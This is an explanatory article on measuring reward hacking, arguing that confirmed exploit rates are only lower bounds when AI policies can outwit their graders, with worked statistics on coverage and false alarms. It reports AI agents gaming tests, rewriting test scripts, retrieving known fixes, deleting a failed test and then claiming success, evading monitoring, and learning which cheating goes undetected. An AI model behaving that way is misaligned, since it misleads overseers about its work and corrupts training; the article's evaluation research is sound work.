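# Why measured exploit rates are only lower bounds once AI policies surpass their graders

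## What an exploit rate measures

Developers train and test many AI systems with automatic scoring. A procedure accepts or rejects each output, and in training each acceptance makes similar outputs more likely. The procedure checks only a proxy for what the developers want, such as passed tests in place of working code, or a high user rating in place of a helpful conversation. A system can therefore get an output accepted by exploiting a flaw in the procedure, without doing the intended task. This is usually called reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. Efroni (2026) defines it more simply in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

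Exploits have become more elaborate. In an early case described in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a simulated claw fooled a human observer by hovering in front of a ball it was supposed to grab. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a repository of models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking. Auditors now publish rates for this kind of behaviour, ranging from below 1% to above 60%. Interpreting these rates requires knowing what the auditors counted, what they divided it by, and who or what identified the exploits.

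### One coding task

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a benchmark built from ordinary programming problems. The AI system under test, here called the policy, receives a folder with a solution template, a file of test cases and a script that runs the solution on those cases. The policy can view, edit and run every file in the folder. The folder leaves out a random 30% of the original test cases, up to ten per problem, and the policy is not told that these held-out cases exist.

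Suppose a problem asks for a program that finds the shortest route between two towns, and a test script checks the program. The script is the grader, meaning whatever accepts or rejects the policy's outputs. In other settings the grader is a model acting as judge, a person or a proof checker. A program that computes routes correctly will pass. A program that fails only when no road connects the towns will also pass if the visible test cases include no such pair. This is an honest error, a wrong output that the grader accepts although the policy was attempting the intended task. A program that opens the file of test cases, looks up the expected answer and prints it will pass too, but this is an exploit. The policy could also exploit the grader by rewriting the test script so that it always reports success.

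The script returns the same result for all of these programs, so finding the exploits requires a second check, the reference. Gabor and colleagues tried three: held-out tests, a language model that judges the work, and a detector for edits to the test files. The lookup program fails the held-out tests, but the program with the honest bug may fail them too, so failing them doesn't prove an exploit. The edit detector catches a rewritten script but misses the lookup program, which changes no test file. A judge that reads the code can in principle tell all of the programs apart. Gabor and colleagues compared the methods with human review and found that the judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases and that the held-out tests added little improvement. The restriction to unambiguous cases matters because ambiguous exploits are the most likely to escape a judge.

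Some exploits produce correct outputs. If the policy copies a published solution, the program works and passes the held-out cases, but the policy has not solved the problem. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) draw a similar distinction for machine-learning tasks, between tampering with the scoring code and accessing held-out data during training. All of these count as exploits because of how the policy got its output accepted. Whether that method is illegitimate depends on the intended task, which the task description may leave unclear. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, gave OpenAI's Astra a chess game meant to measure "your ability", with a chess engine available. Astra used the engine in 20 of 20 runs and never disclosed it. After Hoang added a file defining one's own ability as one's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five runs. Five runs are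 few, but the contrast suggests that some of what an auditor labels as exploiting is a disagreement about the task.

A policy's own account of its behaviour is evidence about an exploit, but it is a poor way to define one. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models showed awareness that their behaviour went against users' intentions, and disavowed cheating when asked. But Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 frontier models and found an explicit written rationale in 72% of the exploiting episodes, which suggests that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

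### Wrong outputs, exploits and confirmed exploits

In an invented example, the grader accepts 1,000 programs, of which 900 do the intended task, 60 are honest errors and 40 are exploits. The reference checks all 1,000 and confirms 25 of the 40 exploits. It raises no false alarms, meaning that it labels no legitimate output an exploit.

| Quantity | Count | Share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|
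| Wrong outputs accepted | 100 | 10% |
| Exploits (true exploit rate) | 40 | 4% |
| Exploits the reference confirms (measured exploit rate) | 25 | 2.5% |

"Wrong" has to include correct programs obtained by a method the task ruled out; otherwise copied solutions would count as exploits but not as wrong outputs. Statisticians often define a grader's error rate as the share of all wrong outputs that it accepts, so the denominator includes wrong outputs it rejected. If the policy had submitted 400 wrong programs, that rate would be 25%. Dividing all three quantities by accepted outputs instead keeps them comparable.

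The three rates are useful to different people. A customer who runs the code cares about the 10%, because a program that fails is just as bad when the error was honest. A developer who wants to know what training is reinforcing cares about the 4%. The auditor has only the 2.5%, and records the 15 exploits that the reference missed as legitimate passes. More test cases for unconnected towns would reduce the honest errors but might not reduce the exploits, so a better grader does not necessarily mean a lower exploit rate.

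### The choice of denominator

An auditor can measure how often a policy tries to exploit a grader by dividing attempts by all runs, including those in which the attempt failed. The share of accepted outputs that are exploits measures how far exploits inflate a score or contaminate a batch of training data, because rejected outputs do neither. Successful exploits divided by attempts roughly measures how well the task resists attack.

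The rates of attempted and successful exploits can differ a great deal. Rogero cites an Anthropic analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, an evaluation with internet access, that documented 2 successful and 16 failed attempts to recover answer keys. Counting only successes would omit 16 of the 18 attempts. If the task were better protected, successes could fall to zero even if the policy kept trying just as often.

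The same cheated passes can give very different exploit rates, depending on the denominator. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 frontier models on 23 offensive cybersecurity tasks. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average and passed without cheating 26.1% of the time. Cheated passes were therefore 15.4% of all runs and 37.1% of all passes. Kouremetis compares the 37.1% with two earlier audits, which found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful traces. Only the 3.4% has a similar denominator. The 0.3% is a share of all logs, including failed runs, so part of the gap between it and 37.1% may come from the different denominators.

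When an auditor counts by task, the share of tasks on which the policy exploits the grader at least once grows with the number of times each task is run. A policy that exploits the grader in 1% of runs, independently on every task, will do so at least once on about 5% of tasks after five runs of each and on about 40% after fifty. Counting by model gives even less information about frequency. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cyber tasks and all five cheated. This shows that cheating is widespread among models, but not whether any of them cheats often.

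Rates from ordinary use have yet another denominator, the total number of sessions. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in around 2%, and severe evasion of monitoring in a similar share. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then announced that the tests were converted. Many of the other sessions may have offered no opportunity for such behaviour, so the rate among sessions that did could be much higher than 2%.

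Exploit rates also depend on the circumstances in which agents are tested. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that agents in groups who rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) describe METR's published cases as examples under particular tasks and set-ups, and decline to treat them as estimates of prevalence. The same caution applies to most of the percentages in this literature.

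### Gray Swan's results of December 2026

On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results. For reward hacking, the tracker reports, for each of 20 models, the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

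A run counts as cheating if the agent tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should not cross. In one example from Faisal, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that several teams reuse. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A log can show whether the agent deleted the file, but labelling the run as cheating also requires knowing that the other team needed the file and judging what the request permitted. The denominator is all runs, so the score is closer to a rate of cheating per run than to the share of accepted outputs that are exploits.

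The score of 0.8% reflects very little cheating. If each of the 25 scenarios had five runs, a single cheating run would produce exactly that score. The true count may differ, because Claude Fable 5.2's score of 4.1% is not a multiple of 0.8%, so some scenarios must have had another number of runs, but one cheating run in 125 is a fair approximation. If the runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval around that result would reach about 4.4%, slightly above Claude Fable 5.2's score. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because runs of the same scenario tend to resemble each other. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, Faisal reports an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The average also doesn't show how cheating is spread across scenarios. An agent that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%.

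We can safely conclude that Gray Swan found very little cheating by GPT-6.2 Astra in these scenarios, and far less than by Gemini 3.8 Flash. Missed cheating could explain the difference only if the labelling missed nearly 99 in 100 of Astra's cheating runs and caught all of Gemini's, which is hard to believe. The difference between Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 is much less certain. Missing four in five of Astra's cheating runs would be enough to produce it, and chance alone might produce it even if the labelling missed none.

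Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, presented the results under the question "The end of reward hacking?" The results cannot show that reward hacking has ended, for two reasons. First, the scenarios are only a sample of situations. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models with exploit rates near zero on standard tasks had higher rates on harder variants. OpenAI concedes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), writing about an earlier model, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Second, even if the scenarios were perfectly representative, the labelling could miss some cheating. A confidence interval accounts for luck in which runs contained cheating, but it is calculated as if every label were correct, so it does not widen to account for cheating that the labelling missed.

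### Two meanings of "surpassing"

Every successful exploit gets past the grader, but the measured rate is not necessarily too low, because the reference may still catch the exploit. For example, the lookup program passes the visible tests, but a judge that reads the code can identify it. The problem arises when a policy also surpasses every available reference. People use "surpass" in two senses.

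In the narrower sense, a policy surpasses a reference if it can produce exploits that the reference cannot recognise with the time, information and tools it has. Missed exploits are then possible by definition, but they may not occur, since a policy might have this ability and never use it. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes how training could lead a policy to use the ability. Without suitable mitigations, AIs may come to understand which misbehaviour people can and cannot detect, and learn to engage in the undetectable kind when it helps to earn high reward.

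In the looser sense, a policy surpasses its graders if it is more capable in general, for instance if it can solve problems that its reviewers could not. Whether its exploits escape recognition is then an empirical question. A script that compares a test file before and after a run will detect any change to the file, however capable the policy, as long as the policy cannot tamper with the script. A less capable policy can also fool its grader, as the simulated claw did with a human observer. Rogero reports that reward hacking becomes more common as coding agents begin to outpace the verifiers of their work, but finds mixed results on whether more capable models do it more often. Those results are themselves measured rates, and a falling rate could mean that policies exploit less, that graders recognise fewer of the exploits, or that policies exploit less only during tests.

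If there are no false alarms, the measured exploit rate cannot exceed the true rate among the outputs examined, however capable the policy is. If the policy can also produce exploits that no available reference can detect, an auditor cannot assume the two rates are equal. The measured rate is then only a lower bound. The true rate may be the same or higher, and the difference cannot be calculated from the count of confirmed exploits. Greater general ability is a reason to suspect that a policy can produce such exploits, but establishing whether it can requires evidence about the particular policy and reference.

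## How missed exploits turn an estimate into a lower bound

The measured exploit rate depends on the true exploit rate and on two properties of the reference. One is its coverage, the share of true exploits that it recognises. The other is its false-alarm rate, the share of all other accepted outputs that it wrongly labels as exploits. Suppose a share t of the accepted outputs are exploits. The reference recognises a share c of these, which adds c × t to the measured rate. It also mislabels a share f of the remaining 1 − t, which adds f × (1 − t). The measured rate, w, is the sum:

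w = c × t + f × (1 − t)

In the earlier example, the grader accepted 1,000 programs, 40 of which were exploits. The reference flagged 25 of the 40 and raised no false alarms, so coverage was 62.5% and the measured rate was 62.5% × 4% = 2.5%. If the reference had also mislabelled 1% of the other 960 programs as exploits, it would have flagged about 35 programs, and the measured rate would have been about 3.5%. The 960 include 60 honest errors, which a reference is especially likely to mislabel because their outputs are wrong.

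*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation to test whether a language model's failure rate is below a chosen limit when another model judges its outputs. It estimates c and f from a small set of human labels and measures w on a much larger set of the judge's verdicts. The equation can then be solved for t.

### Coverage and the missing upper bound

If there are no false alarms, the second term is zero and w = c × t. Because coverage cannot exceed 100%, the measured rate cannot exceed the true rate. If every output on the reference's list is an exploit, the list cannot be longer than the full list of exploits. A more capable policy may lower the coverage, and so the measured rate, but the measured rate still cannot exceed the true rate.

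To put an upper bound on the true rate, an auditor needs to know a minimum for coverage. Without false alarms, the true rate is w / c, so a measured rate of 2.5% means a true rate of 4% if coverage is 62.5%, and 25% if coverage is 10%. If coverage is 2.5%, every accepted output is an exploit. An auditor who knows that coverage is at least 50% can conclude that the true rate is at most 5%. Once a policy surpasses every available reference, the auditor no longer has this knowledge of coverage and can't set an upper bound.

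Auditors normally measure coverage by testing the reference on outputs that someone, usually a human expert, has already labelled, and counting how many of the exploits it recognises. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the human labels are imperfect, the judge's estimated sensitivity (another word for coverage) describes its agreement with the human rather than its accuracy. Suppose human reviewers find 100 exploits and miss another 100, and a model judge recognises 95 of the first group and none of the second. The calibration will give a coverage of 95%, but the real figure is 47.5%.

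The paper's correction for human error requires knowing the human error rates, and it requires that human and judge err independently, given whether the output is really correct. Independence seems unlikely for exploits, because one that resembles honest work would tend to fool both. Medical statisticians have the same difficulty when they evaluate a new test against an older, imperfect one. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) derives bounds on the new test's accuracy in that case, and uses them to bound how common the disease is.

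Even a careful validation can leave out the cases that matter most. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, had two people label 39 runs that a benchmark had passed, then compared the labels with their model judges' verdicts. The judges matched the people on all 31 runs where the two people agreed. This suggests that the judges are accurate on clear cases, but it doesn't measure their accuracy on the eight runs where the people disagreed.

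### What verdicts establish without calibration

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, ask what we can learn from language models' verdicts about how common something is when nobody observes the true labels. They first show that, without outside evidence about how accurate the verdicts are, the true share can be anything from 0 to 1.

Suppose a judge labels 6% of accepted outputs as exploits. Its verdicts might be unrelated to the truth, so that it labels 6% of the real exploits and 6% of everything else. In that case c = f = w, and the measurement equation becomes w × t + w × (1 − t) = w, which is true for every value of t. The auditor would see the same 6% whether none of the outputs were exploits or all of them were.

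Most people would expect a good judge to do better than chance. Their evidence for this comes from outside the verdicts, for instance from cases where they know the answer, and the bounds can only be as good as that evidence. Chen and colleagues show that assuming the judge flags exploits at least as often as other outputs isn't enough, because the two rates could still be equal.

Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. The same proof applies to a panel of five judges if we replace the single verdict with the pattern of five votes. Some older statistical methods estimate accuracy from agreement among raters, but they typically assume that the raters' errors are independent. Chen and colleagues reject that assumption for language models, which share training data and are often trained on one another's outputs. They also show that if a procedure always returns a confidence interval,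 and that interval is guaranteed to contain the true share 95% of the time whatever the judges' accuracy, then it must return the entire range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

*BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, shows that two model judges can agree with each other and still disagree with a person. Its judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, agreed on 93.6% of the runs. Of the runs they agreed on, 23 also had a clear human label, and the judges' shared verdict matched that label in only 18. Most of the runs chosen for human labelling were difficult, so this result does not estimate the judges' overall accuracy.

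Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a related result for the grader itself. They study reinforcement learning in which an automatic grader accepts or rejects each response, and they call every wrong response it accepts a hack, including honest errors. They suppose that a monitor has the complete training record, including all prompts, responses and verdicts and the policy's parameters and gradients. Because training responds only to the verdicts, this record would be the same whether all the accepted responses were correct or some were wrong, so no monitor that uses only the record can tell which is the case.

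The record contains the responses, but a reviewer who reads one and sees that it is wrong is using knowledge about the task that the record doesn't contain. A reference adds this knowledge. Moya and colleagues propose audits that reveal whether particular responses are correct, and show that such audits can help training to reduce hacks. Their solution requires the auditor to label those responses correctly, which the auditor can't do when a policy surpasses the reference.

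### Bounds from limits on the error rates

An auditor can get a useful range without knowing the exact error rates. Suppose outside evidence shows that the reference has a sensitivity of at least a (the share of exploits it recognises) and a specificity of at least b (the share of all other outputs it correctly clears). If the reference flags a share w of all outputs, Chen and colleagues prove that the true exploit rate lies between (w + b − 1) / b and w / a, with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1.

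Both limits on t follow from the measurement equation. False alarms can only add to w, so w is at least c × t. Since c is at least a, w is also at least a × t, which means t is at most w / a. For a given t, w is largest when the reference recognises every exploit and raises false alarms on a share 1 − b of the other outputs, the most the evidence allows. So w is at most t + (1 − b) × (1 − t), which means t is at least (w + b − 1) / b. Chen and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no verdicts, nobody can narrow this range without further information.

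A test of the method used 1,000 responses that experts had already checked for toxic content, so the true share, 65.0%, was known. GPT-4 labelled 56.2% of the responses toxic, with a sensitivity of 79.5% and a specificity of 87.1%. Using these two figures as the limits a and b gives a range from 49.7% to 70.7%, which contains the true share. Claude-2 labelled only 27.2% of the same responses toxic. Its sensitivity was 34.5%, so its range was wider, from 15.6% to 78.9%. As an estimate, either model's raw share would have been too low, and Claude-2's would have been less than half the true share.

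The following table applies the formulas to a measured exploit rate of 2.5%.

| Coverage is at least | True rate, with no false alarms | True rate, with specificity of at least 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5% to 2.8% | 1.5% to 2.8% |
| 50% | 2.5% to 5% | 1.5% to 5% |
| 10% | 2.5% to 25% | 1.5% to 25% |
| Unknown | 2.5% to 100% | 1.5% to 100% |

Weaker evidence about coverage raises the upper bound but does not change the lower bound. The bottom row describes an auditor whose policy surpasses every reference. A coverage figure measured on other exploits is a useful substitute only if the reference detects the policy's own exploits about as often as it detects those.

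Epidemiologists faced the same problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, starts from a test that never gives a false positive. Without further assumptions, the share of people infected lies between the share who have tested positive and 100%. Stoye traces the idea behind this bound to 1989 work by the economist Charles Manski. The same mathematics applies to capable AI policies, but they make it harder to find the outside evidence that would narrow the range.

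### Confirmed exploits and certified outputs

Reviewers can also get an upper bound without knowing the coverage. Suppose they examine 1,000 accepted outputs, confirm 60 as exploits, and certify 700 as sound, perhaps because a trusted proof checker verified exactly what the task asked for. They cannot decide about the other 240.

If the confirmations and certifications are all correct, at least 60 and at most 1,000 − 700 = 300 of the outputs are exploits, so the true rate is between 6% and 30%. Both ends are possible because the 240 undecided outputs could all be legitimate or all be exploits. The range is 24 percentage points wide because the reviewers reached no decision on 24% of the outputs.

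The lower and upper bounds on the exploit rate rest on separate evidence. The rate is at least 6% because reviewers confirmed 60 of the 1,000 outputs as exploits, and at most 30% because they certified 700 others as free of exploits. If the reviewers had merely found nothing suspicious in those 700, all 1,000 outputs could still be exploits, and the upper bound would be 100%.

Chen and colleagues extend this to judgements that are only mostly correct. If at least 90% of the confirmations are right, at least 54 of the 60 are real exploits, and the lower bound falls from 6% to 5.4%. If at least 90% of the certifications are right, at least 630 of the 700 outputs are sound, and the upper bound rises from 30% to 37%. The same error rate moves the upper bound much further because there are far more certified outputs than confirmed exploits. A 1% error rate among the certifications would add seven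 possible exploits, more than the six removed by a 10% error rate among the confirmations.

A capable policy may also produce exploits that reviewers certify by mistake. If they certify at most a share s of all exploits, then at least 1 − s of the exploits are among the 300 outputs without a certificate, so the true rate is at most 30% / (1 − s). This upper bound is 37.5% when s is 20% and 60% when s is 50%. When s is 70% or more, the bound is 100%, so the certificates give no useful upper bound.

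Stoye warns against assuming that negative results are reliable, because the assumption itself restricts how common the condition can be. Suppose an auditor whose reference labelled 25 of 1,000 programs as exploits, as in the earlier example, assumes that at least 99% of the other 975 were legitimate. This modest-sounding assumption gives an upper bound of about 3.5%, but the true rate in that example was 4%. It is equivalent to assuming that coverage was at least 72%, meaning that the reference recognised at least 72% of exploits, when coverage was actually 62.5%. Stoye recommends stating assumptions about sensitivity directly, so that readers can compare them with other evidence and question how they are justified.

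### Sampling error

The bounds so far apply only to the 1,000 outputs that the reviewers examined. If those outputs are an entire batch of training data, the bounds need no adjustment for sampling error. If they are a random sample of a policy's accepted outputs, the true rate among all its accepted outputs could lie somewhat outside the bounds.

An exact 95% interval for 60 confirmed exploits in 1,000 outputs starts at about 4.6%, and the corresponding interval for the 300 outputs without a certificate ends at about 33%. If the outputs are independent and the reviewers' judgements are correct, the exploit rate is therefore between about 4.6% and 33% with at least 95% confidence, accounting for both missed exploits and sampling error.

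Collecting more outputs reduces only part of this uncertainty. If the reviewers examined a million outputs and reached decisions in the same proportions, the range would narrow almost to 6% to 30%, and further outputs could not narrow it beyond that. A conventional confidence interval around the measured rate would run only from about 5.95% to 6.05%. That interval would accurately describe how often the reviewers confirm an exploit, but the true exploit rate could still be five times as high.

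Estimates of the share of exploits a reference catches also have sampling error, which is often large because exploits are rare. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, tested monitors on the runs of a small agent that had to reconcile orders with delivery records. The agent could inflate its score by removing orders from the list or by marking them complete without evidence. Only 14 runs contained such an attempt. One monitor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught nine of them, a coverage of 64% with a 95% interval of 39% to 84%. Dividing a measured exploit rate by 39% instead of 84% to correct for misses roughly doubles the result, even though the labels in this experiment were reliable.

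Feng and colleagues account for this uncertainty by adjusting their test's threshold for the number of human labels. With 100 human labels and 10,000 verdicts from a judge, every practical method they compared did worse than a test given the judge's exact error rates. The problem would often be worse for exploits. If 4% of outputs are exploits, a random set of 100 contains about four, which is far too few to measure coverage.

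### False alarms

By the measurement equation, the measured rate is a lower bound only if false alarms do not outnumber missed exploits. When exploits are rare, this allows very few false alarms. If 1% of outputs are exploits and coverage is 60%, the reference can mislabel at most about 0.4% of the remaining outputs before the measured rate exceeds the true rate.

Kezendirane's experiment shows errors in both directions on the same runs. Of the 58 runs, 14 contained an exploit attempt, 35 were honest failures and 9 were honest successes, so the true rate was 24%. With one prompt, a small monitor, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 13 of the 14 attempts but also flagged 20 honest failures and 4 honest successes, which would have given a measured rate of 64%. With a different prompt, the same monitor caught four attempts and raised no false alarms, for a measured rate of 7%. Only the 7% is a valid lower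 bound, because the first prompt's false alarms pushed its measured rate far above the true one, even though it caught many more attempts.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite flagged 10 of the 58 runs, of which nine contained attempts and one was an honest failure. Its measured rate of 17% was below the true rate because it missed five attempts and raised only one false alarm. An auditor normally can't assume that misses outnumber false alarms, since the number of missed exploits is unknown. It is safer to re-examine the flagged outputs and multiply the measured rate by the share confirmed as attempts. Here that share is nine out of ten, which gives 15.5%, a valid lower bound however many attempts the monitor missed.

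Re-examining flagged outputs is practical because there are usually few of them, and reviewers have a specific claim to check for each one. METR used two methods to find suspicious runs by OpenAI's o3 model. On one set of tasks it looked for unusually high scores, and on a second set it asked another model to report suspected exploits. Both methods had a very high false-positive rate, so the number of flagged runs could not serve as a lower bound until someone had checked them.

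In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) apply a strict version of this approach. They audited all 2,912 trials by 14 models on the benchmark's 26 long engineering tasks. Language models read every trial, and a person then checked each counted finding against the commands, the instructions and the grader. A trial counted as an exploit attempt only if its commands showed that purpose, for example by editing the program that collects the agent's changes or searching through the private seeds that generate hidden tests. The policy's stated reasoning could support a finding but was not required, because models reveal very different amounts of it.

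After people checked the language models' findings by hand, 38 trials, or 1.3% of all trials, were counted as containing an attempt. The denominator includes trials that earned nothing, so 1.3% is not the share of accepted outputs that are exploits. The hand-checking makes false alarms unlikely, so 1.3% is a credible lower bound on the rate of attempts under the benchmark's definition. But it does not limit the number of missed attempts, because people checked only what the models had already found. Cole and colleagues say that observing no attempts by a model does not establish that there were none.

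### The 6% in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*

Thaman used fixed rules to detect exploits in the logs, such as one that flags any run in which the agent reads the grader's private metadata. To validate the rules, Thaman reviewed a random sample of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs. Three of the flagged runs (6%) were false alarms. In all three, the agent had listed the contents of a directory but had not used the metadata.

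This 6% is the share of flagged runs that were legitimate. It is not the false-alarm rate f in the measurement equation, which is the share of legitimate runs that the rules flagged. Confusing the two would greatly change the lower bound. Across all models and tasks in the standard environment, the rules flagged 6.5% of runs. If 94% of those flags were correct, the lower bound is 94% × 6.5%, or about 6.1%. If the rules had flagged 6% of all legitimate runs, nearly all of the flags could be false alarms, and the lower bound would be about 0.5%.

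Thaman describes the reported rates as lower bounds because undetected exploits remain possible. Strictly, they are lower bounds only after false alarms are subtracted. With only 50 flagged runs in the sample, a 95% interval for the share of false alarms reaches about 17%, which would reduce the 6.1% to about 5.4%. This correction hardly matters for the average.

False alarms matter more for individual models with low rates. All three false alarms concerned leakage, which is the use of information that was next to the task but not part of it. Leakage makes up 24% of the exploits in the benchmark, so a sample of 50 flagged runs would be expected to contain about 12 cases, and three mistakes would be a quarter of them. Leakage was the main kind of exploit for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the other models with rates between 0.6% and 0.9%. The deduction from their rates should therefore be more than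 6%, and a reader might reasonably doubt whether a model at 0.6% exploited anything at all.

Thaman recognised no exploits in the 50 unflagged runs. This is some evidence of good coverage, but a sample of this size is compatible with missed exploits in up to about 7% of unflagged runs, enough to double the average rate. The 7% limit also applies only to exploits that a person reviewing the logs would recognise, so it isn't an upper bound for a policy that surpasses that person.

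### Disputed definitions

Two auditors can agree on everything that happened in a run and still disagree about whether it counts as an exploit. The same measured rate can therefore be a lower bound under one definition of an exploit and too high under another.

In *OWE-Bench*, ten of the 38 attempts came from a task that asked for a program to convert unfamiliar engineering drawings into editable models. The agents submitted programs that returned models, or parts of them, copied from the public worked examples. Cole and colleagues call this the least clear-cut kind of attempt. Without it, the count falls to 28 trials, or 1.0%. They also list 11 borderline cases they chose not to count, such as taking measurements with an edited copy of a checking program. Adding these to the 38 would give 49, or 1.7%. A reader who regards copying the examples as fair can accept 1.0% as a lower bound, but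 not the 1.3% that counts all 38 attempts.

The stage at which exploits are counted can matter even more. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, reports that 13.8% of 1,300 runs contained at least one action that looked like an exploit, and that 10.2% submitted a clear attempt to bypass the grader. None of these attempts earned any reward, so the measured exploit rate among accepted outputs was zero. *SWE-Marathon* describes its rates as lower bounds because its audit finds only exploits that leave traces or set off an alarm. The zero is also a lower bound, since an attempt that got past both the grader and the audit would have earned reward without being counted.

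Luo and colleagues define violations narrowly. They call a pass unearned if it doesn't demonstrate the intended ability, and a violation only if there is also evidence of a specific way of cheating, of intent, and of relevance to the grade. In one unearned pass, an agent retrieved only the opening words of a web page, then claimed that the page stated facts that weren't in the retrieved text. Luo and colleagues did not count this as a violation because there was no evidence that the agent was targeting a weakness in the grading. Another auditor might well call it an exploit, since the agent got credit for a check it hadn't made.

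When the two people in that study classified 39 runs as legitimate, unearned or violations, they disagreed on eight, and the same person was harsher every time. A larger sample wouldn't cancel out disagreements that all go in one direction. One option is to count only the runs that meet the narrowest reasonable definition of an exploit. This gives a valid lower bound for everyone with a wider definition, though it may be far below the rate some of them would find.

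### Carrying a rate over to other tasks

A lower bound applies only to the population of outputs the auditor sampled from. Many benchmarks make cheating easy or tempting because ordinary tasks would produce too few exploits to study. Suppose a policy exploits 30% of tasks with a planted shortcut, and one ordinary task in 100 offers a similar opportunity. If the policy behaves the same way in both settings, those opportunities would produce exploits in 0.3% of ordinary tasks. Quoting 30% as a minimum for ordinary use would overstate that rate by a factor of 100.

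The mistake can also go the other way, because ordinary work may contain opportunities to cheat that the benchmark lacks. Thaman measured the same models under several conditions. Protecting the grader better and making the checks stricter reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. Making the honest solution harder, while leaving the opportunities for cheating unchanged, raised o3's rate from 11.8% to 19.6%. A rate measured under one of these conditions is therefore not a lower bound for the rate under another, even on the same benchmark. Luo and colleagues likewise present their rates as descriptions of the set-ups they tested, not as tendencies of the models. Their runs differed in whether the agent could reach the internet or read a project's version history, which sometimes contained the solution.

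Evidence from OpenAI suggests that realistic test conditions improve forecasts of misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares forecasts for four releases in the GPT-5 series with what happened after release. Simulating ordinary use gave better forecasts than baselines built from adversarially selected production data. The main remaining difficulty was simulating tools realistically. This is a serious limitation for exploits because so many of them involve files, test scripts and network access.

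The same problem arises within a single benchmark if auditors read only the runs that look suspicious. Suppose they pick the 200 most suspicious of 1,000 accepted outputs and confirm 12 exploits. The rate among the outputs they read is 6%, but the valid lower bound for all 1,000 is 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%, because the 800 unread outputs could contain anywhere from zero to 800 exploits. If the auditors had chosen the 200 at random, they could have used 6% as an estimate for the whole set, with an allowance for sampling error. In three families of tasks where METR had found exploits by searching high-scoring runs, it then read every run and found far more, because many attempted exploits had failed and so had not produced high scores.

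## What current audits have been found to miss

The best evidence of how many exploits real references miss comes from auditors who examined runs that an earlier check had already accepted or searched. These auditors have repeatedly found more exploits. The evidence is strongest for test suites. It is weakest for human reviewers because auditors seldom have a more reliable check to compare them with.

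### Copied solutions

Tests can't distinguish a copied solution from an original one if both are correct, so adding more tests wouldn't prevent copying. This is a serious weakness in benchmarks such as SWE-bench Pro, in which agents must fix bugs that people have already fixed in public software. An agent with access to the internet or the project's version history can look up the fix and submit it.

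In June 2026 Cursor, a company that makes coding agents, had a model audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on this benchmark. The auditor read the problem and the full log of each run without seeing whether the run had passed. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that in 63% of the successful runs the agent had retrieved the known fix. It found the fix on the public web in 57% of all runs and in the project's version history in 9%. Sometimes the test environment contained a hint that a fix existed. In a task from a related benchmark, an agent tried to reproduce a bug in the program jq, but the installed copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem, which pushed it towards searching for the solution.

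Cursor then removed the version history, limited internet access to installing packages, and reran the benchmark. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. These drops are good evidence that lookups had raised the scores, but they are a poor way to count lookups. If Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs, those runs made up about 55% of all runs, and failing all of those tasks would have lowered its score by about 55 points. The score fell by only 14 points, so Opus could apparently solve most of them without the lookup. An auditor who counted exploits by the drop in score would have found about a quarter of them.

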